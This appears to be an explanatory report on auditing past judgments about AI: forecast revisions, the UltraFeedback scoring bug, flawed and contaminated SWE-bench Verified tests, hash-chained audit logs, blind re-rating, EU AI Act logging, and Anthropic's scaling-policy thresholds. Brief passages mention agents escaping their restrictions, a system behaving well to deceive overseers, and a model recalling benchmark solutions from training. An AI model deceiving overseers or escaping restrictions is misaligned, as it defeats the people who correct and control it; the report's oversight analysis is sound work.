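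A long deadline can hide a misjudgment of how soon AI will do something. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in 2026, about 14 years before the deadline, yet the forecast still gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over the 15 years from 2026 to 2040, they would have given 2026 only a 4% chance, for a much worse score of 0.92. Asking for probabilities at several dates would have shown whether they expected the event much later.

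Some forecasters revise their methods as well as their numbers. The AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate its own development, originally relied on METR's task-length measurements to predict when AI would take over coding. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group says that its modelling and evidence have noticeably improved, while its forecasts have moved only slightly earlier. It delayed the update partly to document the changes to its model. This documentation lets readers see when the reasoning behind a forecast has changed, even if the dates have not.

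### A published change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has recorded his predictions in more detail than most people. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a human in any office work by 2032 (Patel, 2025). The main reason he gave was that language models didn't improve with practice as employees do, and he saw no obvious way to change that within a few years.

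On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

The 2025 essay allows a rough check of that recollection. Patel wrote then that AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent, so his even bet on 2032 implied that superintelligence was probably seven or more years away. His memory of his old view seems sound. But his view seems to have changed less than "the better part of a decade" might suggest, since the essay shows he already thought something close to superintelligence was quite possible by the early 2030s.

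The two essays also show which part of the argument changed. Patel gives a lot of weight to progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and it has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research is largely similar work, in which a machine can try many ideas and check whether each one helps, so AI could automate that research first and overcome its other weaknesses afterwards. He also cites METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

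Patel still holds his old premise that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he describes himself as one of the main people to have argued this over the previous year and a half, and he still rejects the idea that current models could automate all office work. But he has changed his view of how much this limitation would delay progress. Without the 2025 essay, people could easily remember him as having simply underestimated AI.

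Patel revised his view because of new evidence about other things, not because a forecast had failed, since neither of the even bets has reached its date. He is also only one public figure, and he chose to explain himself. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts after the same METR report, but people who kept their old views, or forgot them, had less reason to write about it.

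### Vague questions and good excuses

Some predictions are written down and dated but still hard to score. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If a robot takes twice as long as a person, Erdil's supporters and critics could reasonably disagree about whether the prediction came true.

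A precisely worded prediction can still be hard to check. The AI Futures Project defines its coding milestone as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to guess what the leading company would have done.

Forecasters and readers can also disagree about what a question meant. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which scenario of AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate or rapid) people would later judge to have come closest, with no option for "none of these". The institute's report at first presented the answers misleadingly. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that outside readers identified the problem and that the institute corrected its report. The readers could identify the problem because they had the question's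 exact wording to compare with the report.

Forecasters may not accept that their thinking was wrong even when a forecast has clearly failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions over about two decades and asked the experts to explain the ones that failed. Many said that they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off and that the predicted event would still happen.

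Such excuses are sometimes true. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 may well have expected one in the 2030s and been wrong only about the timing. But people preparing for AI risks need the right timing, because a safety measure planned for 2035 won't help with a system that arrives in 2026. People also seldom apply the "almost right" reasoning to their successes, though an expert whose forecast only narrowly came true should learn from how close it was to being wrong.

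These excuses are easier to judge when forecasters wrote down their reasons before the result. If a forecaster wrote that a prediction depended on a certain law passing, and the law didn't pass, the excuse is fair. If the forecaster mentions the condition only after the forecast has failed, there is less reason to believe it was part of the original argument.

Writing predictions down doesn't help if people predict the wrong things. A forecaster can earn excellent Brier scores by giving very low probabilities to many unlikely events, which is partly why predicting no change did so well in the 2022 tournament. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's staff could have predicted the result of every required test and probably been right about most of them, but they would still have missed the model's flattery because none of those tests measured it.

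## Finding old errors in stored records

People who keep full records of their judgments can later find errors they didn't anticipate. In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found such an error in a dataset that other developers had already used to train chatbots.

### Bad answers with top scores

The dataset, UltraFeedback, contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models. In place of human raters, GPT-4 rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and wrote a critique with an overall score. *UltraFeedback* (2023) described the dataset as at least twice as large as any other of its kind.

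A team at Hugging Face used the overall scores to train a model called Zephyr 7B Beta. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the highest-scoring of the four answers to each prompt became the "chosen" one, and a random one of the other three became the "rejected" one. Training pushed the model towards the chosen answers, so if a bad answer wrongly received the highest score, training would push the model towards it.

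Staff at Argilla sorted the chosen answers by score, read the ones at the top, and found that some were clearly poor. When they displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, they found very negative critiques beside scores of 10. In the bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (2023), dvsrepo, a member of Argilla's team, explained that scores of 1 or less had turned into high ones. Dvsrepo had checked a few hundred answers with a score of 10, and most were useless according to the critiques.

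So GPT-4 had judged these answers correctly, but the dataset stored the wrong number. The human mistake was to rely on the numbers without reading enough of the critiques. Argilla could find the error because the dataset was public and included the reasons for each score. Outsiders can't inspect the ratings that AI companies keep private.

According to Wu, people discovered this bug months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Argilla's account differs on both points. The bug report is dated 27 November, less than two months after the October paper, and Argilla had traced the bug to about 2,000 of roughly 63,000 examples, or 3%. The much larger change, in about 30,000 examples (Argilla's *Introducing Notus*), came from Argilla's decision to choose the answer with the highest average of the four ratings instead of using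 the overall score.

Many of those 30,000 changes probably corrected nothing. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that GPT-4 often gave the chosen and rejected answers identical scores, so a small change in method could easily swap them. *Helpful or Safe?* adds that reducing four ratings to one verdict forces a choice between values when the most helpful answer isn't the safest.

### What Argilla repaired

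According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's makers and to the Hugging Face team, which ran an extra experiment to check the new way of choosing answers. Argilla also published its own version of the dataset and trained a model called Notus on it, otherwise following Zephyr's recipe.

It then began cleaning the original scores. A colleague of dvsrepo's checked the critiques with a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and found about 1,800 answers with a score of 10 but a negative critique. People still had to check the results, because the program rated one critique 99% positive despite its complaint that the model had "provided no output".

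The program's output also suggests why nobody had noticed sooner. Anyone who checked only the overall correlation between scores and critiques would have been reassured. Among the 62,670 chosen answers that scored 5 or more, higher scores tended to go with more positive critiques (a correlation of 0.35). But among the 9,964 that scored 9 or more, the correlation was −0.60, so the highest scores tended to go with the worst critiques.

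The error was also hard to see in benchmark scores. The datasets used to train Notus and Zephyr differed on the best answer almost half the time, yet Notus scored 91.4% to Zephyr's 90.6% on one chatbot benchmark and 7.30 to 7.34 on another. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm the bug did, because Argilla changed its method of choosing answers at the same time as it removed the faulty scores. It planned to compare the two methods after fixing the scores.

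Correcting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it, which according to Argilla included Zephyr and Tulu. When Argilla inspected UltraFeedback, it also missed that the dataset contained questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that developers were using to test the resulting models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed this out after Argilla had trained Notus on those questions.

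### Tests that marked correct answers wrong

SWE-bench Verified measures whether AI can fix real faults in open-source software, using automated tests to check each fix. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500 of them. Three engineers judged each problem independently.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), so at least 16% of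 the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail. The engineers in 2024 may have missed such flaws because a test looks reasonable to someone who has only the official fix in mind. The flaw shows only when a different correct fix fails the test, and by 2026 OpenAI had thousands of attempts to examine.

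Some successes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and in one case its reasoning contained details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

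Experts can also get the reference answers wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems for which specialists had supplied solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared to have got several wrong. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

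Each of those errors would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points, and readers would have blamed the model. An overseer who assumes the answer key is correct will make this mistake more often as models improve, because a larger share of the model's apparent errors will be errors in the key.

In both cases, a model's apparent failure prompted the review. Reviewing apparent failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient. If a coding test accepts a faulty fix, or a model makes the same mistake as the specialist, the result looks like a success and nobody has a reason to check it.

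### What an audit log should hold

Overseers can learn from these cases what to record about their own decisions. The table gives an invented example, in which a reviewer approves a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

| What to record | Example | How it helps later |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment | Approved for release | Fixes what the reviewer decided |
| Reasons | No dangerous advice in 400 test conversations | Shows which step went wrong |
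| Confidence | 5% chance of a serious error in the first month | Allows scoring across many decisions |
| What the reviewer knew | Test report of 3 March; no results yet for children's doses | Separates a bad decision from bad luck |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, test set and grading rules | Lets others repeat the test and find related decisions |

Version information is easy to overlook, but it matters most for correcting past errors. If a team discovers that one version of its grading rules was faulty, it can look up every judgment made under those rules. Without that information, it would have to re-examine every judgment or guess which ones were affected.

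The log must also show whether anyone has changed an old entry. A hash chain does this with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, a change of one letter produces a completely different code, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two texts that share one. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. Write the first entry and calculate its code.
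2. Copy that code into the second entry, and calculate a new code for the whole of the second entry.
3. Continue in the same way, so that each code depends on every earlier entry.
4. Regularly give the latest code to someone outside the team, or publish it.

If $r_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two texts together, the code for that entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

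If the reviewer later changes "5% chance" to "25% chance" in entry 3, the code for entry 3 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 4. The reviewer could recalculate the codes for entry 4 and everything after it, but the last code would then differ from the one the outsider holds. If no outsider holds the last code, anyone who controls the log can rebuild it without leaving a trace.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left an entry out. It would have preserved UltraFeedback's wrong scores. Overseers who find a mistake should add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

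### Judging again without the old label

A good record doesn't help if people reread it only to confirm that they were right, and raters can readily defend even a choice they never made. Blind re-rating avoids this by having an overseer judge an old item again without seeing the first judgment, then compare the two.

People often disagree with themselves when they rate AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better, but the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

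Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how unreliable each rating was. Suppose everyone has a steady preference, and each rating misstates it with probability $q$. Two ratings agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

$$(1-q)^2 + q^2$$

This equals 68% when $q$ is 20%, so on these assumptions one in five of the original ratings was wrong. The true figure could be lower if some people changed their minds over the three days. The formula also doesn't account for people who rated the two answers as equal.

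Self-agreement is much higher when clear rules determine the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and encountered the same phrases again weeks or months later. The labels matched in more than 99% of cases, although repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person sorted news articles by topic twice and scored about 0.80 for self-agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same task.

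Interpretation is harder to repeat. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A reviewer of AI conversations might likewise flag the same worrying passage twice but call it deception the first time and confusion the second.

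AI judges are also inconsistent on some tasks. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent model on a set of chatbot conversations, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

When a rater's two ratings of the same item conflict, the second may be no more accurate than the first, even though the rater has more experience by then. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts, and their new scores agreed with each other far better than their old ones had. But the researchers had deliberately included texts on which the two had disagreed widely, so agreement would probably have risen even if neither had improved. A third judgment, or the reasons given for the first, would be better evidence of which rating is right.

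People can also review their old reasons without knowing which are their own. In *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, with the names removed. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons and did not uphold the other 221. In 188 of the 500 pairs, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it.

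This suggests that people will admit many mistakes when nobody asks them to defend themselves. But the study had no comparison group that saw the names, and the participants also read one another's reasons, which may be what changed their minds.

Blind re-rating finds errors that vary from one occasion to the next. It would probably miss consistent errors, such as the raters' mistake about the robot hand, because only better evidence can expose them.

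### How many records to reread

Overseers can't re-rate everything, so they have to choose which judgments to check. Searching where errors seem likely, as Argilla did with the top scores, finds more of them for the same effort. But it can't show how common errors are overall, and it misses errors in judgments that look fine. A random sample covers the judgments nobody has reason to doubt, including the tests a model passed.

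If a share $p$ of the records contains an error, a random sample of $n$ records includes at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of records with an error | Chance that 300 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The UltraFeedback bug affected about 3% of examples, so a random sample of 100 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one affected example. A few hours of reading before training would probably have been enough to find the bug, provided the reader looked at the critiques as well as the scores.

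The formula holds only if the reader recognises every error. If the reader recognises only a share $r$ of them, $p$ becomes $p \times r$. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one error in 300 records falls from 95% to 78% if the reader recognises half of the errors, and to 26% if the reader recognises a tenth. A team that finds nothing in 300 records may therefore have few errors, or readers who miss them. It can tell the difference by secretly adding known errors and counting how many the readers catch.

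### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the companies that supply these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 gives the organisations that use the systems a similar duty and requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

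Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

None of these four articles applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) postponed the deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

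Even then, the required logs could lack what an overseer needs to find a misjudgment. A log might show that a system gave a job applicant 62 points at 10:03 and that a recruiter rejected the applicant at 10:04. It would not have to show whether the recruiter read the application, doubted the score or had a separate reason. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 12 also requires the log to identify the people who verified a match, but not to give their reasons.

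The logging rules also concern systems in use, and don't require a developer to record why a rater preferred one chatbot answer to another or why an executive approved a launch. Six months may be too short a time to keep logs when errors emerge slowly. An employer might need years to discover that a system had been rejecting good applicants, and could lawfully have deleted the logs by then.

### Privacy, volume and defensive writing

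A reviewer usually needs the original question to judge an old answer again, and that question may contain medical or family details. One solution is to store the conversation separately and put only its hash in the log, adding a random string before hashing so that nobody can work out a short text by guessing. If a user asks, the company can then delete the conversation without breaking the log's hash chain, but nobody will be able to re-rate that answer afterward.

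Logs of AI agents can also be too long to read. In the physics study by Chandra and colleagues, one DeepSeek agent produced 23 million tokens (words or parts of words) on 50 problems, about 460,000 per problem. The researchers used automated analysis to look for agents that had escaped their restrictions. This saves time, but Argilla's experience with critiques shows that someone has to check the automated analysis too.

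Rereading short judgments is more manageable. Each participant in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues spent about 26 hours on the original labels and 15 hours reviewing the reasons, or 28 seconds per reason. At that speed, reviewing 300 records would take a little over two hours. Re-examining a launch decision would take much longer, because the reviewer would have to read the test reports behind it.

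The hardest drawback to measure is the effect on what people write. A reviewer who expects managers or lawyers to read the log may list every conceivable risk before every launch, so that some entry will always seem to have predicted what went wrong. Those warnings would be no more informative than those of testers who are uneasy about everything. Other reviewers may write as little as possible and share their real doubts in conversation.

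Asking reviewers for a probability and scoring it later makes it harder for them to avoid blame by listing many risks. Companies could also promise not to use the log to discipline staff for honest mistakes. That promise would work only if reviewers believed it, and a court could still order the company to hand over the log.

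## Written risk thresholds for successive AI models

A company can write down in advance which capabilities would lead it to treat a future model as dangerous. Anthropic has done this since September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can compare three years of its judgments about successive models with the rules in force at the time.

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model's abilities passed a threshold, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the next level. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

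### The biology threshold from 2023 to 2026

| In force from | What would call for stricter safeguards |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks |
| October 2024 | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons of mass destruction |
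| March 2025 | As before, plus a higher threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states |
| February 2026 | Separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons |
| May 2026 | The novel-weapons threshold now requires a model that can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared them early because it expected a model to need them soon. They include classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous content) and tighter security against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, stayed at ASL-2.

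Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new, stricter safeguards. Its policy required them unless the company could establish that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

By autumn 2026, the harder question was whether models had reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. On 1 September, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not. Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, while treating that model as able to help with known weapons (CB-1). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

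In November, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which people used the model on two difficult research problems. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

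### Whether the 2025 precaution was a mistake

In February 2026, a laboratory trial seemed to suggest that Anthropic had been too cautious about Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes how 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, about half of them with access to AI models from mid-2025. The two groups had similarly little laboratory experience at the start, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on a scale. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

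That is four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI more than tripled the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate, the trial would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

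AI helped novices much more on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The two results don't contradict each other, because knowing the right answer is different from carrying out a procedure by hand, but together they leave it unclear how much AI would have helped a would-be attacker in 2025.

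Anthropic's decision in May 2025 depended on whether it could establish that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, and it said it couldn't. Even a clear result in 2026 wouldn't make that decision a misjudgment, because Anthropic had to decide without that result.

An invented example shows how little the trial needs to change. Suppose Anthropic had put the chance that Opus 4 gave novices dangerous help at 30%, and that a trial would detect such help 80% of the time. After a trial that finds nothing significant, the chance is

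$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 8\%$$

The 0.95 reflects the trial's 5% false alarm rate for harmless models. If leaving out safeguards that turn out to be necessary is 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, adding them is worthwhile whenever the chance that they are needed is above 2%. Adding them would have been the right choice both before and after the trial.

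Test results from before the release would be much better evidence of a misjudgment. If they had shown that Opus 4 was clearly below the threshold and managers had ignored them, the precaution would have been wrong by the policy's own standard. A large trial of Opus 4 itself could show that the safeguards had been unnecessary, but not that Anthropic should have known this in May 2025.

The decision to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 deserves the same check, and a mistake there would matter more. People have less reason to look for one, because the company added no safeguards for anyone to call excessive.

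Evidence of this kind also arrives late. Anthropic says laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. When Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models, Anthropic had already reached Claude Opus 4.6. Such results can still correct the company's view of an old model, but by then it has to decide about a newer one.

### Judgments without a passing mark

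Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic then replaced them with a requirement to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified show that this concern is justified. But without a passing mark, it's harder to show later that a judgment was wrong.

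Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have put it above. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by overall impression, and that this usually leads to good decisions. He had been more worried in February, when he supported the release of Opus 4.6 but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

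Anthropic could commit to a threshold in advance and still keep some flexibility. Before the next exercise, it could write that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would normally count as crossing CB-2, and that staff may depart from this if they publish their reasons. Readers could then see whether the company had departed from its threshold and judge its explanation.

Putting a number in a threshold wouldn't end every argument. The policy's threshold for automating AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic in autumn 2026 was close to that, and Mowshowitz objected when the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, though both sides could at least say what they disagreed about.

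Judging each model by comparison with the last one can also hide how much capabilities have grown overall. If every model is 10% more capable than the last, each step looks modest, but the eighth model after the first is more than twice as capable as the first. A mistake about one model can also carry over to the next. Anthropic was somewhat unsure about Mythos 5.1, and it based its judgment of Opus 5.5 partly on how similar the two were. Anthropic also cited specific weaknesses, which are a better basis because someone can test whether a later model still has them.

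### Revising the policy or moving the standard

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, with the largest change in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, says the company cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

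For known biological weapons, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For novel weapons, it plans to extend those protections to more uses and advise governments, but it recommends that the industry adopt stronger safeguards that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat.

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, governments moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. It adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development.

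Some of this is clearly learning. Nobody could know how ambiguous the biology tests would be until models began to pass them. But the risk that competitors wouldn't cooperate was foreseeable in 2023, and a company that simply didn't want to keep a commitment would also remove it before it became difficult to keep. Anthropic described its 2023 hopes in 2026, so its account may contain some hindsight. The original policy shows what the company promised, but not how likely it thought success was.

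GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new public reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself.

Smaller revisions can be just as hard to interpret. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. Those are sensible reasons to relax the deadline, but a three-day overrun is weak evidence that the interval needed to double.

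On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. The argument may be right, but the company made the change just before it had to meet the standard, so outsiders have reason to ask whether it could have met the old one.

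Anthropic changed the novel-weapons threshold again in May 2026, saying it did so to match the danger more closely. The 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a state programme, whereas the new one requires a model that can replace scarce expertise. That sounds harder than helping an expert, so the threshold is harder to reach. But the new wording also covers teams with only millions of dollars, which makes it stricter in another respect. Anthropic used the new wording to judge Opus 5.5, since it cited the model's limited ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

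Judging the next model under both the old and new wordings of the threshold can show whether the revision changed the result. If Opus 5.5 is below both, the revision made no difference for that model. If it is below only the new one, the revision decided the outcome, and the company should give readers a stronger defence of the change.

Readers can make this comparison because Anthropic keeps old, dated versions of the policy on its website, along with copies showing the changes for many revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It doesn't list such a copy for the February 2026 rewrite, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves. The versions also don't show what Anthropic knew when it changed the wording. Outsiders would need the dates of internal test results to see whether Anthropic changed a threshold before or after a model approached it.

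The current policy requires the company to describe lapses in safeguards in its regular Risk Reports, and to assess there whether certain decisions to use models inside the company still look reasonable given new information. Reviewers may fall into outcome bias unless they separately consider what was reasonable at the time. The policy doesn't require the company to revisit an old judgment that a released model was below a threshold.

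Outside review has a similar gap. It is mandatory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and if the public report also leaves out important information. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to get the review most likely to find the mistake. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review even when none is required.

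### Errors that stay hidden or do lasting harm

Better records help only if evidence of an error appears while people can still act on it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that the worst dangers from AI arise when this doesn't happen. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth reasons that if this process works for making AI safe, humanity will probably survive. An AI catastrophe would therefore probably come from a problem that trial and error couldn't fix, so people trying to prevent one should concentrate on such problems.

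Two well-known possibilities are a sudden jump in ability, which would require developers to get the first such system right, and a system that behaves well to deceive its overseers. In the earlier model of accumulating errors, $o$ is zero for an error that leaves no visible sign, and $c$ is zero for an error that nobody survives to repair. Because the model multiplies the shares, getting better at recognising errors cannot make up for a zero in $o$ or $c$.

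Defenders of gradual deployment, including OpenAI, reply that small steps expose errors early. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a dangerous flaw should first appear in a model too weak to do great harm. Developers can also make some hidden problems visible, for example by training a flaw into a test model and checking whether auditors find it. The people working on a problem therefore have some control over whether they can solve it by trial and error.

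When Anthropic's biology filters blocked too many harmless questions, users ran into the problem directly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related interruptions by about 85% in testing. Anthropic can also catch some dangerous use. In September 2026, it said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

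A missing filter is easy to overlook because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the biological-weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026 and downgraded its verdict from February. This is the clearest case of a corrected judgment in the policy's history, and Anthropic could make the correction because whether a filter was running is a matter of fact. A wrong judgment about what a model could help someone do might have stayed hidden for much longer.

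Gradual deployment also rests on the assumption that small steps between models bring small increases in danger. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point, when someone finds a way around the weaknesses that limit current models, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's tests will detect it in advance. The change might not come with a new model, since users could discover a better way to use a model that had already passed the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation in its assessment of misaligned AI, which is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

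### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

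Developers who wait at this stage can fix known faults before they build on them. OpenAI found the cause of its goblin problem too late to fix it before building GPT-5.5.

But errors in this area have taken much longer than six weeks to surface. The missing filters went uncorrected for 11 months, and OpenAI needed about four months to trace the goblins. The extra time may be enough to repair problems Anthropic already knows about, but it probably won't reveal many new ones.

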